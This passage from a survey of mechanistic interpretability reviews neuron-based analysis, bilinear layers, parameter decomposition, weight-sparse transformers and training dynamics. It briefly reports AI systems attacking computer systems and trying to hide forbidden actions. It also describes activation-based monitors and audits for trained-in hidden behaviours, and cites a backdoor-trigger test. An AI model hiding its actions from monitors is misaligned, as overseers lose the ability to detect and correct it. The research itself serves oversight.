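However, an attribution graph's nodes come from the dictionary. If two dictionaries shared 30% of their features and a graph drew its nodes at random from one of them, about 9% of its edges would connect two shared features. The real figure is probably higher, because strong and frequently active features are more stable. Treating a particular edge as a property of the model would still be unsafe without repeating the analysis with another dictionary. The choice of examples can also change the result even when the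 features stay the same, as it did for CircuitSteer's circuits.

Grouping features by hand may hide some of this variation. One dictionary might divide Texas into features for its cities and its politics, and another into features for its name and its location. If a researcher labels both groups "Texas", the simplified graphs will look the same. The graphs may well describe the same mechanism, but their agreement depends partly on who grouped the features. A fair test would have different people group the features without seeing each other's graphs, then check whether their groups predict the same effects of interventions.

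### The return to neurons

Some researchers now argue that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata contends that the best-known evidence for superposition had other causes. In the image model InceptionV1, hardly any neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

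For language models, Cammarata examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated functions seem to have developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

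The 90% figure depends on the same kinds of judgement as any other label. Cammarata notes that it changes with the threshold below which researchers ignore an activation, and with what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers could count these as one broad topic or several. Cammarata therefore advises against treating the figure as precise.

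A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by 2.9%. Using neuron descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations, and these simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

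Even an overly broad label can distinguish a neuron's passages from random text, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and it also checks the effect on the model. However, it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

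Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at neurons' outputs. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed to the word "John" in prompts with little in common, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have different roles on different prompts, so this doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

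The evidence that models use few neurons is harder to generalise. The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model and exclude a shared expert that processes every token. A pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once that expert is counted. Its tests cover 23 open models, each allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss.

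| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number still rose because they have so many more. Even if individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, these results suggest that a complete explanation of one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of them. An explanation of a single behaviour may need far fewer, and the non-profit research lab Transluce has found neuron circuits that are sparse and faithful.

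If neurons prove to be good units, circuit explanations need not depend on a dictionary's seed, size or training data. Two teams studying the same model would start with the same neurons, but they would still have to choose prompts, replacement values and a cutoff for the circuit, and they could label the same neuron differently after reading different texts. They could partly check these labels against the neuron's output vector, which depends only on the model's weights.

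Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

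These tests provide less evidence about unusual situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that interpretability was originally meant to help people anticipate behaviour nobody had seen before. Even if loss rises by only 2.9% on average, the weak activations could matter a great deal on a few prompts. Researchers who want to rule out dangerous behaviour would have to test those prompts directly.

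### From full explanation to more immediate uses

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less focused on explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but it now gives priority to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

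Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their outputs. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. People also need to find out what caused recent cases of AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic uses such translations to help monitor deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary defence.

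Non-unique explanations are less of a problem for monitors, which researchers can judge by their hits and false alarms. They matter more when researchers investigate why a model misbehaved, because two plausible internal explanations may imply different causes and remedies.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that is hard to understand by studying the parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out. These are likely to be unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

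Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend giving it fewer resources. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave SAEs a lower priority after the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

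The compression argument is a good objection to explaining a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour, which doesn't require summarising all the weights. The essay's assessment of the field's practical results is also out of date. Anthropic now runs monitors based on internal activity, and examining neurons has helped auditors find hidden behaviours. But these successes mostly involve detection and investigation, and don't depend on a complete circuit.

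As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks. Because a pattern across many neurons doesn't depend on any one edge or feature, it may be more stable than a circuit. But researchers usually find such patterns by contrasting examples that show a property with examples that don't, so the result still depends on their choice of data. For example, CircuitSteer's steering vectors were robust to changes to individual edges but not always to a change of contrast texts.

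## Reading weights, training sparse models and studying how models learn

Researchers who study features or neurons instead of heads still have to choose texts on which to observe a finished model. Some researchers try to depend less on those texts by reading a model's weights directly, training models whose circuits are easier to isolate, or following how a structure develops during training.

### A layer that researchers can read from its weights

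A weight is the same for every prompt, so an explanation drawn from weights alone would not depend on a sample of prompts. In an MLP block, the main obstacle is the nonlinear function, which makes the effect of one input depend on the others in complicated ways. Many current models use a gated version of the block, which multiplies two projections of the input x:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is the nonlinear function. Another matrix then turns g(x) into the block's output. A bilinear MLP simply leaves out σ:

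g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this change to take the layer apart without running it. If w and v are the rows of W and V for one neuron, the neuron's activation is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

The matrix w vᵀ records how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. For any output direction, researchers can add up the neurons' matrices, suitably weighted, to get a single interaction matrix Q. The order of the inputs in a pair makes no difference, so they can average Q with its transpose. The result is symmetric, which means that it splits into perpendicular directions eᵢ (eigenvectors) with strengths λᵢ (eigenvalues):

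xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

This equation is exact for every possible input.

In an invented example with two inputs, x₁ is 1 if the current word is a negation and x₂ is 1 if the context suggests a negative word such as "bad". A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) has the activation x₁x₂. Its symmetric interaction matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The decomposition is

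x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

| Negation, x₁ | Negative context, x₂ | First term | Second term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron is an AND gate because the two terms cancel unless both inputs are present. Swapping w and v would change the weights but not Q, so it wouldn't affect the method's result or the layer's output. However, the eigenvectors are the mixtures x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. "Negation and negative context" is a clearer description, but a researcher can give it only after finding out what x₁ and x₂ stand for.

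### What the weights showed in image and language models

Pearce and colleagues first studied small classifiers of handwritten digits, where each digit provides a natural output direction. The strongest eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy.

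The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design masks without running the model. Adding one of these masks to an image made the classifier mistake the image for a chosen digit. Some masks exploited a flaw the researchers had seen in the weights. Classifiers trained without added noise used pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Reading weights removes the need to choose further data for the analysis, but the weights still depend on the training data, as this flaw shows.

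That choice returns with language models, because a deep layer has no ready-made output directions like the ten digits. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a training text, a dictionary size and a random seed. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a circuit much like the example above, which activates a "not-good" feature when a negation occurs together with features for negative words. The two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude (0.62 and −0.66) were enough to predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.76 when the feature was active. The researchers picked this circuit because it was clear, but in three models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

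In deeper models, researchers can decompose each eigenvector again in terms of the layer before it, but the number of eigenvectors then grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg doubt that this repeated decomposition would help with realistic models, which also have attention layers between the MLP blocks.

Later work extended the mathematics. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a replacement for the activation function σ that is meant to keep the weights readable and perform as well as standard gated layers. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reads the shape of learned features from an autoencoder's weights, but the autoencoder must still be trained on a model's activations. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to write a whole transformer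 as one tensor (an array with more than two dimensions). This tensor changes with the input, so researchers have to choose an input before they can examine the tensor.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use weights to compare entire models made of bilinear layers and a similar kind of attention. Their measure is equivalent to

similarity(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²] × E[|B(x)|²])

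where A(x) and B(x) are the models' outputs and E averages over normally distributed random inputs. The researchers can calculate this average exactly from the weights, without drawing any inputs. Suppose A outputs x₁ and B outputs x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is zero in every test example, the models look identical, but their similarity is only 0.71. In a real test, the researchers trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparisons on clean images missed the change, whereas the weight-based measure detected it and traced it to the digit 9.

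A similarity of 1 guarantees that two models compute the same function, apart from a positive scale factor. Lower scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the choice of random inputs, which may not resemble the activations that real text produces.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices of an ordinary trained model into simple parts, so unlike bilinear methods, it does not require a special architecture. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested a version of the method on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

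VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part UVᵀ responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network estimates each part's importance g at every token, from 0 to 1. VPD then scales each part by a strength m between g and 1, and trains the decomposition so that the model's output hardly changes. It chooses some strengths at random and others adversarially, to change the output as much as possible. Training also favors decompositions in which few parts are important at once.

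The adversary guards against effects that cancel out, which can also mislead circuit searches. Suppose one part raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a search could wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 2. VPD checks for such effects by testing many combinations.

The decomposition used 9,972 parts, and an average of 205 were important per token. The table shows the model's prediction loss (lower is better) with various parts switched on and the remainder Δ left out.

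| Parts switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Important parts, with others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Important parts only | 2.94 |

The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was also robust only to a weak adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the decomposition still leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

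The number of parts VPD uses depends much less on dictionary size than the number of features a transcoder uses. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times as many parts, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them by that experiment's measure, while transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. The parts themselves may still differ even when their number is stable.

VPD also found computations that a circuit made of attention heads would divide up. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query part and one key part produce attention to the previous token in several heads at once, although a researcher might reasonably label one head "the previous-token head" because it attends mostly to that token. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts had little effect.

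VPD still depends on data and method. It learns what is important from a body of text, and researchers must decide how much weight to give each of the five terms in its objective. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that they chose the best terms. To find a circuit for a particular behaviour, they still search for the parts that matter on relevant prompts. A language model wrote the labels, and its labels for two parts left out that they respond mainly to a token's position near the start of the text.

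### Models with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so training discourages the model from spreading a concept across many parts of the network.

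The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when every other node's value was replaced with its average over the training text. A node was a single neuron or a channel in attention or the residual stream, and an edge was one nonzero weight. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

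One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its two neurons and attention channels have only 41 edges in total, so Gao and colleagues think researchers might be able to find such a circuit without prompts for the task.

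Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from open brackets over the text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted failures on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it.

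In a LessWrong summary, leogao (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Their connections are fixed weights, unlike the edges in an attribution graph, which researchers calculate for one prompt. But Gao and colleagues still used prompts to decide which connections belonged to a task. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and less important components have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect this circuit to be difficult to trace without task prompts.

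Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a sparse model wider can improve both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Small circuits that mislead

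Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that some were artifacts of the search.

In one test, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with a pronoun. Drori replaced the correct pronouns with nonsense answers, requiring "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some indication of a problem. Still, a small circuit with high accuracy is weak evidence that the model performs the task that way.

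The resulting circuit also depended on the random seed. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched on prompts where the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the circuits these searches found gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave it an average of 0.81.

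Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori replaced removed parts with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. This difference may have contributed to the problems Drori found. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reports similar problems when searching for circuits among the parts it produces, and recommends testing many combinations of removals, as VPD does.

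### When a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and find the tokens where its predictions change most. They then give the passages containing these tokens to a language model, which writes up to 100 short programs meant to describe when the weight matters. One program, for example, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

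To test a program f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where f applies. They repeat this with the weight restored only where f doesn't apply. For each case they calculate

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss / increase when the weight is gone everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only at digits leaves an increase of 0.0002, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it everywhere except at digits leaves an increase of 0.0008, a recovery of 0.2. The program passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and f applies to no more than half of all tokens.

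The researchers then tested the best program on text the language model had not seen. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a high average score that was clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | On ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
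| Drori's ordinary model | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The gap between them is modest on the original text but grows to a factor of six under the strict test, because most of the apparent explanations of ordinary weights held only for the original sample. Part of the gap could arise because single weights in ordinary models have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

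Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but that count includes all the zeros. The limit of half of all tokens also allows very broad descriptions. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. A successful program describes only when a weight matters, for example at the word "import", and not what the weight does there.

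### Whether sparsity merges circuits for different wordings

Wu and colleagues, who developed the CEAP scoring method, tested whether having few connections forces a model to reuse one circuit for every wording of a task. They gave Gao and colleagues' sparse models two coding tasks, each written in several templates, and found that the models used different circuits for different templates. One of the tasks was choosing between single and double quotation marks, so a nine-edge circuit that works on one set of prompts may only partly explain how the model closes strings.

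In sparser models, the overlap between circuits for different templates of the same task rose substantially, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level. If sparsity had led the model to find one algorithm per task, overlap should have risen mainly within tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be using the same neurons for more unrelated purposes. Sparser models may also have fewer working connections that can form circuits, which would raise every overlap. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it provides no good evidence that sparsity stops circuits from changing with a prompt's wording.

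### Why one checkpoint is not enough

All these methods describe a model at one moment, usually after training. *Position*, the 2026 paper that argues for studying how models learn, contends that such a description can't explain why a structure exists. For example, examining a single checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training) can show that a neuron responds to a certain kind of input, but not whether training kept the neuron because it was useful or merely never removed it.

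The paper uses class-selective neurons as a cautionary example. These neurons respond mainly to one output category, such as one kind of object in an image, and they looked promising for interpretability because their meaning was clear. Researchers then found that this selectivity harmed performance, and later work explained it as a remnant of early training. An accurate label for such a neuron could therefore still give a false impression of what makes the trained model perform well.

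Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the paper's main example of success. They form abruptly early in training, just as models become much better at learning from examples in a prompt. Later studies found that this ability to learn from examples can fade as training continues, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. A researcher who looked only at the final checkpoint could therefore underestimate what the heads had contributed earlier.

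When two changes happen together, one may not have caused the other, so the paper favours experiments that alter training. In one, researchers changed when a model developed an internal representation of syntax and confirmed that this development led to its later improvement in grammar. In another study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how each model behaved on unfamiliar inputs. These experiments can show which results depend on the random seed and which recur across seeds.

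Comparing checkpoints doesn't by itself avoid the problems of circuit discovery, because researchers still have to choose prompts and measures at every checkpoint, and an unstable method could make an unchanged mechanism appear to develop. Comparing weights can help. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues followed a bilinear model as it learned modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The model answered its training examples correctly long before it suddenly succeeded on new ones. Its weights kept reorganising after that jump, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

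The paper's larger aim is a theory that predicts what a training run will produce, so that developers can correct or design it. Researchers can already predict overall loss, but specific behaviours are harder. They have tried to predict which passages a large model will memorise from smaller models and earlier checkpoints, but the predictions are not yet accurate enough. The paper acknowledges that safety teams can't wait for a complete theory and will sometimes need to fix models after training.

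### How far the alternatives reach models in use

| Approach | What it makes unnecessary | What data or method still decides | Use on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | Prompts for tracing one layer | The features to explain in a deep model | After converting its layers |
| Parameter decomposition | Heads or neurons as fixed units | Training text, objective and prompts for each circuit | Direct, but shown only on small models |
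| Weight-sparse training | A learned feature dictionary | Task prompts, search method and replacement values | Through a second, sparse model |
| Training history | Reliance on one checkpoint | Measures and prompts at each checkpoint | With saved checkpoints or new training runs |

Converting an existing model into a bilinear one may take less training than starting from scratch. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, into a bilinear version with relatively little data, and its loss was close to what they would have expected from full training. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original.

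Gao and colleagues explored leaving the original model unchanged. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change across the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for line endings in code had a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so this approach again relies on a learned translation that depends on data. The edits also show only that the two models share some usable information, not that they process it in the same way.
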